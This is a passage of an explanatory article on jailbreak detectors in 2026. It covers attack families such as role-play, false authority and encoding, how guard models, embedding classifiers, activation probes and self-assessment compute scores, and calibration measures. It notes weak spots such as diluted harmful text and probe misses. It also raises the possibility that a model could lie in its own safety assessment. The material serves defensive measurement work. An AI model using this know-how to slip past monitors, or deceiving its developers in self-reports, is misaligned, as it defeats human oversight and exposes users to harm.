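# Jailbreak detection in 2026: what classifier confidence means and how stable attack patterns are

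## Jailbreaks, detectors and the terms used to measure them

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to get a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to comply with a request that its safeguards are meant to block. Developers try to catch jailbreaks with detectors, which are classifiers that score a prompt, a response or a whole exchange for harm or for a jailbreak attempt. Companies and researchers publish accuracy figures for these detectors, and many detectors attach a confidence to each verdict. Anyone who relies on these figures needs to know what the scores mean and whether the attacks used to test the detectors still work on the newest models.

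### Safety training and what a jailbreak adds

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and nothing in that stage teaches it to refuse requests. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Through this further training, the model develops a tendency to refuse when someone asks, say, how to make a weapon, but the tendency holds better for some wordings than for others. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) note in *Guarding the Guardrails* that models may become more vulnerable the further a request's form is from the examples in their safety training.

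A jailbreak keeps the harmful aim of a plain request but changes how it is presented. It may set the request inside a story, claim an authority the user does not have, or encode the text. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 plain requests to eight openly downloadable models, then sent the same requests again after transforming them with known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and from 1.56% to 16.67% for requests about violent crime.

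Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, and Maple and colleagues could not determine why. The models may have failed to decode the disguised requests, or the automated judge may have failed to read disguised answers. The models may also have recognised the disguise and refused for that reason alone, which would be a different skill from recognising harm.

### Prompt, template, technique, family

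A "well-established" attack pattern can refer to an exact prompt, a template, a technique or a family, in order from narrowest to broadest. A template is reusable wording into which an attacker can insert different harmful requests. A technique is the general idea behind a template, such as role-play or false authority, and it stays the same when the wording changes. A family is a group of techniques that work by related mechanisms.

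Giarrusso and colleagues sort prompt-based attacks into seven families. One family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, includes role-play, fictional framing, and presenting a request as harmless research. Maple and colleagues use four families, divided into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and place role-play in the same category as templates. Because families differ in breadth between the two schemes, a finding about families in one cannot be applied to the other without first mapping between them.

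How stable attack patterns are across model versions depends on whether one tracks exact prompts, templates, techniques or families. An exact prompt can stop working while its template still works with a few words changed. A technique fails only when every template built on it fails, and a family counts as working as long as any one of its members works. Persistence is therefore easiest to claim for broad categories, where the claim is least informative. For example, "role-play attacks still work" may be true for years even if every role-play prompt from the first year has stopped working. A detector that matches known wording doesn't benefit from a technique's persistence if the new prompts are worded differently.

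A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the threshold for "most" varies between studies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* defines universal jailbreaks more loosely, as consistent strategies that work across many queries, and treats them as the greatest risk. A jailbreak that is universal on one model version may not work on the next.

### Why developers put detectors around a model

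Safety training leaves gaps, so developers add other safeguards, each meant to catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence in depth and describes developers combining safeguards in training and deployment with monitoring afterwards. Detectors belong to the deployment stage. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

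A separate detector is also quicker to change than the model it protects. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest general-release model, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier within about two weeks. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure is little evidence of how well it would block the next technique in the same family. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

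Detection also depends on what the detector reads. An answer written in code words looks harmless unless it is read with the prompt that defined the code. Anthropic therefore replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. The change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a safeguard in order to measure it).

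### Is it harmful, is it a jailbreak, did it work?

Published figures for detectors often run together three questions:

- Is the request harmful?
- Is the wording a jailbreak attempt?
- Did the attempt succeed?

OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of checks that software developers can place around their own applications, handles jailbreaks and harmful content separately. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* defines jailbreaks as attempts to get past safety or policy constraints by manipulation. The check focuses on "adversarial intent to elicit restricted outputs, not on general harmful content itself". OpenAI gives the example of a bare question about how to make a bomb, which the jailbreak check should not flag. That question belongs to a different filter, described in OpenAI's *Moderation*, which scores text against categories such as hate, violence, self-harm and illicit advice, whatever the wording.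 The jailbreak check returns a yes-or-no flag with a confidence between 0 and 1, and OpenAI suggests acting on scores of 0.7 or higher. A confidence of 0.05 for the bomb question would therefore not mean that the question is harmless.

Other detectors divide the work differently. WildGuard is a guard model, a language model trained as a detector. Its instructions, which *Conf-Guard* (2026) reproduces, are to judge whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. They don't include a verdict on wording. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, combines the questions, describing classifiers that detect "potential misuse, including jailbreak attempts".

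What counts as an error depends on whether a detector is meant to flag harm or jailbreak wording. If a user asks for a recipe inside an elaborate role-play about an AI without rules, a filter for jailbreak wording should flag the prompt, but a filter for harm should let it through. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 detectors, labelled such prompts benign. By that rule, specialised jailbreak detectors had a median false-alarm rate of 50.4% on benign prompts in jailbreak form, against 14.2% for general-purpose language models doing the same job. One product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the harmful attempts but also flagged 81.9% of the benign ones. Many of those false alarms would have been correct answers if the task had been to spot jailbreak wording, but they are errors for a company that wants to block only harm, because its users have harmless requests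 refused.

OpenAI's test of its jailbreak check has the opposite weakness. The positive examples are 18,673 jailbreak conversations from three collections, and the negative examples are 12,433 synthetic conversations generated from prompts that were neither harmful nor adversarial. The test includes no undisguised harmful questions and no disguised harmless ones, which are the only cases on which a harm filter and a jailbreak filter should disagree. A good score therefore shows that the check can tell attacks from ordinary chat, but not that it follows OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak.

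Errors are even harder to count because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. To the user, a block inside the margin is a false alarm, but Anthropic intended it. Anthropic likewise calls a jailbreak "minor" if it unlocks only behaviour inside the margin, even though the classifier failed to block something it was set to block.

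### The basic measures

The invented counts below are for a detector that screens 1,000 conversations in one day. It classifies requests as harmful or harmless and blocks whatever it flags as harmful. For simplicity, every harmful request in this example uses jailbreak wording.

| Conversations | Flagged and blocked | Let through | Total | Judged a successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in jailbreak wording | 90 | 10 | 100 | 4 |
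| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 | – |
| All | 108 | 892 | 1,000 | 4 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful attempts that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. The flag rate takes in all traffic and ignores whether the flags were right, so it is 108 of 1,000, or 10.8%. All of these depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags. If the operator raises the threshold, the detector will flag fewer harmless conversations and miss more attacks. (A score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance that something is wrong.)

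Suppose that 12 of the 18 wrongly flagged conversations were harmless questions in jailbreak wording, and that everything else in the harmless row was plainly worded. If the detector's task is instead to spot jailbreak *wording*, those 12 flags are correct. With the same detector and the same flags, the detection rate becomes 102 of 112, or 91%, and the false-positive rate drops from 2% to 6 of 888, or about 0.7%.

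The last column depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. In six of the ten attempts that got past the detector, the model refused or gave an inadequate answer. The judge ruled the other four successful. The attack success rate is the share of all attempts that the judge rules successful, in this case 4 of 100, or 4%. It therefore depends on the detector, the model and the judge.

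Judges disagree a great deal, partly because researchers have no standard definition of success. Maple and colleagues found that some studies count any response without an explicit refusal as a success, while others require a real attempt at an answer or a response that fulfils the harmful aim. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also requires the answer to be relevant to that aim, detailed and accurate. The choice of standard can determine whether an attack appears to work. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes. The count fell to 4 (2.7%) when the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final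 responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Even with an agreed definition, a judge's mistakes bend the rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the effect as a formula. If *α* is the true success rate, *TPR* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *FPR* the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then on average

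measured rate = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports 46% for one system because it makes more false negatives than false positives, and 60% for the other because it makes more false positives.

The formula also shows an inconsistency in the MLCommons results. When checked against human labels, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and marked 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. If those error rates held across the whole benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would be rated 37.9% unsafe, but the measured average under attack was only 18.65%. The human-labelled responses were probably much harder to judge than most. The published error rates are therefore a reason to be cautious about the headline figure, but they cannot be used to correct it.

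The measured success rate depends as much on how many tries the attacker gets as on the judge. If the 100 attempts in the table were ten harmful requests tried ten times each, and the four successes fell on four different requests, then 4% of attempts succeeded but 40% of requests did. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published attack success rates usually count requests. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% after 392 tries. They took the number 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 sampled responses per request to choose from, while its rival scored 31% with only one.

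Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, the judge scored at least one reply as a success. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

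## How detectors turn a conversation into a score

Detectors compute their scores in different ways. Some read only the user's prompt, some read the response too, and others take measurements from inside the model they protect. Most return a number between 0 and 1, but two detectors that both return 0.9 for the same prompt may have computed unrelated quantities.

### Guard models and the "unsafe" token

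A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it produces the next token, it computes a raw score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative, and a higher logit makes the token more likely.

The developer of a guard model wraps the conversation in fixed instructions that ask for a short verdict, then reads the logits of the possible verdicts. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, answers "safe" or "unsafe", and another called QGuard compares "yes" with "no", as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SelfGrader*. The softmax function turns the two logits into shares that add up to 1. If *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* the logit of "safe", then

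score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)),

where exp(*x*) is the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Logits of 2 and 0 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88. Logits of 12 and 10 also give 0.88, because only the difference between them matters. With two options, softmax amounts to applying the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), to that difference.

The score ignores every other token. If "Sorry" has a logit of 5 in the same position, "unsafe" gets only 0.05 of the probability across the three tokens, but the two-word comparison still gives 0.88. Training should make this rare in a guard model. It can happen more easily if a developer reads the same two logits from a general-purpose model that never learned to answer in those words.

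Developers can also divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the logits in the example give 0.73 instead of 0.88. The ranking of conversations stays the same, and so does the guard model's plain verdict, since a score above 0.5 remains above 0.5. But a developer who blocks at 0.8 would now let this conversation through.

A guard model that answers several questions, as WildGuard does, can produce a separate score for each. Anthropic runs several detectors on the same conversation. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes them as prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models, each watching for a particular kind of harm. A low score from a biology detector is therefore not evidence that the conversation is free of fraud. Claude Fable 5's biology detectors are smaller, separate AI systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving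 Fable 5's biology safeguards*, and requests they block go to a less capable model.

Some guard models, such as GuardReasoner, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so the verdict's logits depend on that reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that the request is harmful, the verdict will nearly always agree and the score will be close to 1, even if another run might have reached the opposite conclusion. To measure that uncertainty, a developer would have to run the guard model several times and count the verdicts.

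### Asking a language model for a number

A general-purpose language model can serve as a detector without extra training. The developer describes the task in a prompt and asks for a verdict and a confidence, either in words such as "high" or as a number. The software then compares the confidence with a set cut-off. OpenAI's jailbreak check works this way, with a suggested cut-off of 0.7.

The model writes "0.85" one token at a time, like any other text. The digits come from what it has learned about how such answers usually look, and no step counts cases or computes a frequency. If the software samples the model's output at random, the same conversation can get 0.85 on one run and 0.6 on the next. The scale may also be coarser than it looks. If a model writes only 0.8 or 0.9 in the upper range, cut-offs of 0.81 and 0.89 will block the same conversations.

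SelfGrader, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, reads the logits of many possible numbers at once instead of waiting for the model to write one. The user's prompt goes into a grading task that lists categories of harm and gives examples of prompts with their grades. The model has to answer with a single token, a number from 0 to 100. SelfGrader applies softmax to the logits of those 101 number tokens, keeps about the 20 most likely, and takes the average grade, weighted by each number's share. It then repeats the process with instructions to grade how benign the prompt is. If *m* is the average grade for maliciousness and *b* the average grade for benignness, then

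score = 0.5 × *m* + 0.5 × (100 − *b*),

and SelfGrader blocks the prompt if the score is above 50.

Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a maliciousness grade of 80, 35% to 20 and 25% to 10. If it reported only the most likely grade, the result would be 80, well above the cut-off, but the weighted average is 41.5. If the average benignness grade is 54, the final score is 0.5 × 41.5 + 0.5 × (100 − 54), or about 44, and the detector lets the prompt through.

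Averaging uses more of what the model computed and removes the randomness of sampling. It also mixes severity with uncertainty. A grade of 50 can come from a model that puts nearly all its probability near 50, or from one that splits its probability equally between 0 and 100. Zhang and colleagues describe *m* as the model's confidence that the prompt is malicious, but they instruct the model to grade how malicious the prompt is.

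The cut-off of 50 is the middle of the scale, and whether a prompt scores above or below it depends heavily on the instructions. In tests on a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SelfGrader let through 12.95% of jailbreak prompts and flagged 1.91% of harmless ones. Without the benignness grade, it let through 1.16% of jailbreaks but flagged 29.26% of harmless prompts. Without the graded examples, it let through 70.27% of jailbreaks. The underlying model was the same each time, so the meaning of a grade of 60 depends on the wording of the instructions.

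### Classifiers on text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A conventional classifier can then learn which lists tend to belong to jailbreaks. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, a model card updated in July 2025, describes one such detector, NemoGuard JailbreakDetect. Its embedding model turns the prompt into 768 numbers, and a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, uses them to produce a label and a confidence. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, such as whether the fortieth is above 0.2, until it reaches an end point, called a leaf.

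According to its download page, NVIDIA's NemoGuard-JailbreakDetect uses a forest of decision trees built with scikit-learn, a software library. In that library, each tree outputs the share of jailbreaks among the training examples in the leaf where the new prompt lands, and the forest averages these outputs to get the score. For example, if a prompt lands in a leaf containing only jailbreaks in 80 of 100 trees, and in an evenly mixed leaf in the other 20, the score is (80 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 100, or 0.90.

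That 0.90 reflects the training examples most similar to the prompt, so it depends on which examples NVIDIA used. The three collections on the model card contain 1,852 jailbreak attempts and 6,361 benign prompts, so jailbreaks make up about 23% of the listed examples, presumably a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. One collection, AdvBench, contributes 520 entries, all labelled as jailbreak attempts. If these are AdvBench's best-known 520 harmful requests, they are plainly worded, and the detector has learned to classify undisguised harmful questions as jailbreaks, even though OpenAI's definition excludes them.

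Two details on the card could mislead an operator. The card describes the score as the confidence of the classification, which may mean confidence in whichever label the detector returned. A score of 0.95 with the label "benign" would then be strong evidence that the prompt is harmless, and an operator who blocked everything above 0.9 without checking the label would also block the prompts the detector was most confident were harmless. The card also reports that the detector missed 4.35% of jailbreaks in a public collection, and elsewhere that it misses malicious input on less than 1% of evaluated examples. Both figures can be right if the second is a share of all examples, including harmless ones, and jailbreaks make up less than about 23% of them.

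The detector classifies what NVIDIA calls "a user-supplied prompt" and doesn't process the response, so its score cannot show whether an attempt succeeded. Compressing a long prompt into 768 numbers also loses detail, and a short harmful passage inside a long harmless document may hardly change those numbers.

### Detectors on internal activations

For each token a language model processes, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A detector can take these as input instead of the text. The protected model computes its activations anyway, so the detector adds very little computation. But the developer needs access to the model's internals and has to refit the detector for each new model.

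AlignTree (2025), a small example, takes two signals from the protected model's activations. One measures how far the activations point in a direction associated with refusing. The other comes from a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between groups. A random forest combines the two signals, so the result is again an average over trees, but these trees sort the model's internal states rather than the meanings of texts.

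*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which combines a simpler activation probe with a separate guard model that reads text. Anthropic built it to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a "constitution", a written set of rules that Anthropic uses to generate training examples for its classifiers.

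### The exchange classifier

The guard model in this system is an exchange classifier, which replaced Anthropic's earlier pair of separate prompt and response classifiers. It first scores the prompt by itself. As the protected model writes its response, the classifier scores the prompt and the response so far together after each batch of tokens. If any score exceeds the threshold, the system blocks all further output.

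Cunningham and colleagues made this change without a new training method. They took their standard prompt classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and added the response to its input. The new arrangement used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because the old response classifier was a smaller model.

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations that they used to represent ordinary traffic. For a sample of 100,000 conversations, that amounts to ranking them by score and setting the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. They call this calibrating the threshold. In statistics, calibration usually means that scores match frequencies, so that about 90% of the items scored 0.9 are harmful. Ranking conversations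 doesn't check that. If Anthropic squared every score and set the threshold the same way, the classifier would block the same conversations, because their ranking wouldn't change.

A single score above the threshold is enough to stop a response, so the outcome for the whole exchange depends on its highest score. A long harmless answer is more likely to be stopped by mistake than a short one because its score has more chances to cross the threshold.

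### From activations to a probe score

The probe has a single formula. At token *t*, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and applies the sigmoid:

*p*(*t*) = σ(*v* · *a*(*t*) + *b*).

Here *a*(*t*) is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *v* is the list of weights, and the sum inside the brackets is the probe's logit, *z*(*t*). When Cunningham and colleagues used fewer layers, the probe missed more of the attacks in a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges.

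By one estimate, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a freakishly high logit, and in a system that stops at the first crossing, one such spike would block a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

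*z̄*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − 15)] / 16.

If one token in a 16-token window has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −2, the average is −1.375, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.20. The first token alone would have scored 0.9997. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through. A longer window reduces the effect of stray high logits, but it can also dilute a short stretch of harmful text.

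In use, the probe replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running figure and gradually gives older ones less weight. The software then stores only one number between tokens instead of the latest 16 logits. Cunningham and colleagues did not try the moving average during training, so the live score is similar but not identical to the one the probe learned to produce.

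### Why the probe needs an unusual loss

Each training exchange has one label for whether the whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to score every token. For the probe in their main tests, Cunningham and colleagues used scores between 0 and 1 from a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, as the labels. The probe was therefore trained to reproduce that classifier's scores, including its mistakes. Yes-or-no labels from the process that generated the training examples worked about as well.

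Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a penalty called the loss, which is usually cross-entropy. With yes-or-no labels, the loss is −log *p* if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, so a confident wrong answer incurs a large penalty.

Now take two exchanges that begin with the same harmless opening. One later turns harmful and the other doesn't. During the opening the probe sees identical activations, so it has to give both the same score, and its total penalty there is −log *p* − log(1 − *p*). That sum is smallest at *p* = 0.5. The ordinary loss would thus push the probe towards 0.5 throughout a passage with nothing harmful in it. (If one such opening in ten led to harm, the loss would push the score towards 0.1.)

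As a forecast of how the exchange will end, 0.5 is perfectly sensible. It is useless for deciding whether to stop the response *now*, because nothing harmful has appeared yet and half the users with that opening will never ask for anything harmful. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the penalty at each token according to how harmful the probe already thinks the text is:

loss = sum over *t* of *w*(*t*) × cross-entropy at *t*,

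*w*(*t*) = exp(*z̄*(*t*)/*τ*) / sum over all positions *t*′ of exp(*z̄*(*t*′)/*τ*).

The weights are a softmax over positions, with the temperature *τ* set to 1. A very small *τ* would put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large one would weight all positions almost equally.

As a simplified example, suppose an exchange has only two positions, with an averaged logit of −3 in the opening and 3 later on. If the exchange is harmful, the ordinary loss averages 1.55, mostly because of the low opening score. With the softmax weights, the opening gets only 0.2% of the total weight and the loss falls to 0.06, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If the exchange is labelled harmless, the same logits give a softmax-weighted loss of 3.04, because nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm. This heavy penalty suits a detector for which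 a single false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

Weighting positions by confidence in *either* direction would not have worked, because it would again have penalized the probe for confidently scoring the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues also tried training on the highest score reached so far, but the probe then learned only from the top-scoring position at each step, and more attacks got through.

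The weighted loss also changes what the score means. The ordinary loss trains a probe to estimate the probability that an exchange like this one turns out harmful. The weighted loss deliberately drops that goal to keep the score low until evidence of harm appears. A probe score of 0.6 is useful for ranking texts and deciding when to stop, but the training gives no reason to read it as a 60% probability.

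### The cascade and its final score

Running a full guard model on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the system works in two stages. An earlier version used two exchange classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. The small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the large one. If running the large classifier once takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage used an average of about 0.33 units per exchange and the second about 0.10, so the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total.

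Replacing the small classifier with the probe removes most of that overhead. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange as the model writes it and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. A false alarm from the probe usually leads to some extra computing rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low. A miss is more serious because the exchange classifier checks only what the probe passes on, so the system can't catch an attack that the probe misses.

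For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe's logit is 1.2 and the classifier's is −0.4, the final logit is 0.66 − 0.18, or 0.48. The sigmoid turns that into 0.62. The probe alone would have given 0.77 and the classifier alone 0.40. Whether 0.62 leads to a block depends on the threshold.

Averaging the two probabilities with the same weights would have given a similar score, 0.60, but the methods diverge when one detector's output is extreme. If the classifier's logit were −6, the final logit would be −2.04 and the score 0.12, while averaging the probabilities would have given 0.42. Averaging logits therefore lets an extreme score from either detector outweigh a moderate score from the other.

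Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier helps because they make somewhat different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's ranking of exchanges agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's ranking than the rankings of two text-reading classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and the classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for that comparison using the same exchanges they used to measure success, which inflates the result, though probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well.

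The cascade also makes logged scores harder to compare. The probe alone scores roughly 94.5% of traffic, while the rest gets a score that mixes two detectors' logits. A 0.3 in one group is therefore calculated differently from a 0.3 in the other, and anyone who pools them should first check how often each corresponds to real harm.

### Self-assessment after the response

Anthropic has since added a detector that needs no second model. In self-assessment, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, introduced in October, the Claude model that held the conversation also rates it. After each response, the system appends a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude's reply states:

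- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how high a priority it should have for human review
- whether Claude refused
- in one sentence, what led to the assessment.

Claude doesn't have to reread the conversation to assess it, because a language model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache. It only has to process the instruction and write the assessment, whereas a separate guard model would have to read the whole conversation from the start. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, reports that the assessment takes about ten tokens and adds under 2% to the computation. The ten-token figure probably covers only the labels, since it leaves little room for a sentence of explanation.

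Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two steps, according to 凤凰网. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic computed the loss only on the assessment, so that Claude would learn to describe a harmful conversation without learning to produce one. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for valid formatting, for the right verdict, category and subcategory, for correctly noting a refusal, and for a priority close to the stronger model's.

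The priority score therefore estimates how urgent Mythos Preview would have rated the case, not the probability of harm. The headline accuracy figure has the same reference point. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, at a 1% false-positive rate. 凤凰网 shortens this to 78% of potential violations, which is a bigger claim. If the stronger classifier misses some kind of misuse, Claude can miss it too without lowering the 78% figure.

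The score also depends on the instruction, as it does in SelfGrader. If an administrator adds a note that a customer is authorised to look for vulnerabilities in a particular open-source system, Claude stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on others. This is convenient for legitimate security research, but it also means that two identical conversations can get different assessments because of text that neither user wrote.

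Anthropic uses self-assessment for monitoring, not for blocking. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it stays out of the rest of the conversation. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation, and human reviewers check accounts with several serious flags in one day. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment would be much less effective as a live filter, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block learns what caused it and can try again.

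O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment asks a model that may already have been misled to judge its own conversation. A separate guard model is weaker, but it was not misled by the prompt that misled the main model. Self-assessment uses the same weights as the main model, with the same persuasive text in its context. O’Shei says it works only if reflection after the response breaks the attacker's framing.

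Claude may sometimes recognize a jailbreak even after complying with it, because assessing the conversation is a new task that Anthropic trained it on separately. By then Claude can also see its own answer, which may be more plainly harmful than the prompt was. The objection is still serious, and an overall catch rate of 78% cannot answer it, because that figure includes conversations in which Claude refused. The jailbreak did not mislead Claude in those conversations, so they should be easier to flag. A more useful figure would be the catch rate among harmful conversations in which Claude complied. Even a high rate there would not rule out deception, since a model that had learned to deceive its developers could lie in the assessment as easily as in the answer. O'Shei expects companies to keep separate controls that the model cannot talk its way past, and Anthropic likewise uses the method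 as one layer among several.

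## What a confidence figure can mean in theory

"95% confidence" in a jailbreak detector can refer to any of four things:

- the score that the detector gave one conversation
- the threshold that an operator chose for flagging conversations
- the statistical interval around a test result, such as a measured detection rate
- an assessor's overall judgement that the system is safe enough.

Even a single product can use similar names for different things. OpenAI's jailbreak check compares the confidence of each verdict with a setting called "confidence_threshold". The confidence depends on the conversation. The operator chooses the threshold based on how many misses and false alarms to accept, and it would stay the same if the detector got worse. A statistical confidence interval describes how much a test result might be due to chance, and it narrows as testers run more trials, even if the detector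 never improves.

An assessor's judgement concerns the evidence as a whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats confidence as a degree of belief in a claim about a system, and compares it to trust in a weather forecaster. If a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the forecast, a figure that describes the forecasting process rather than the weather. Similarly, an assessor could be only 60% confident that a detector stops 99% of attacks.

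### Calibration and ranking

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration, the match between scores and frequencies, for classifiers in general. For an attack score the definition becomes

P(attack | score = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* between 0 and 1.

No finite test can check every possible score, so researchers sort the scores into bins, often ten of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between scores and frequencies, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

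ECE = sum over bins *m* of (*n*(*m*) / *n*) × |*f*(*m*) − *s*(*m*)|.

Here *n*(*m*) is the number of items in bin *m*, *n* the total, *f*(*m*) the share of attacks in the bin and *s*(*m*) its average score. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared error,

Brier = (1/*n*) × sum over items *i* of (*p*(*i*) − *y*(*i*))²,

where *p*(*i*) is the item's score and *y*(*i*) is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless item. Lower is better for both measures.

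AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item:

AUROC = (pairs in which the attack scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all attack–harmless pairs.

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two invented detectors each score the same 100 conversations, of which 10 are attacks.

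| Detector | Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 for every attack, 0.85 for every harmless conversation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.10 for every conversation | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Detector A ranks every attack above every harmless conversation, but it is badly calibrated, since none of the conversations it scores 0.85 is an attack. It would make no mistakes with a threshold of 0.9 but would block every conversation with a threshold of 0.7. Detector B is perfectly calibrated and has a much better Brier score, but its scores don't distinguish attacks from harmless conversations.

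A perfect AUROC ensures that some threshold separates attacks from harmless conversations, but a high AUROC doesn't ensure that a detector will catch many attacks at a threshold that flags few harmless conversations. If every attack in a family scores above 94% of harmless conversations and below the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless conversations will miss the whole family. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. A detector with an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks caught only 11.4% of them at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, but caught them all at a threshold that flagged 7.6%.

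An ECE figure can also mislead, because there are two ways to compute it. Guo and colleagues measure confidence in whichever label the classifier returns, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does the same for guard models. Under this method, an attack score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence that a conversation is harmless. Suppose 500 conversations score 0.9 and 400 of them are attacks, while another 500 score 0.1 and none are attacks. The detector is right 900 times out of 1,000 at a stated confidence of 90%, so its ECE is zero. But one in five of the conversations it flags is harmless, twice the share that a score of 0.9 implies. The second method bins conversations by attack score and gives an ECE of 0.10, which is more useful to an operator who acts on flags.

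### Correcting the scores

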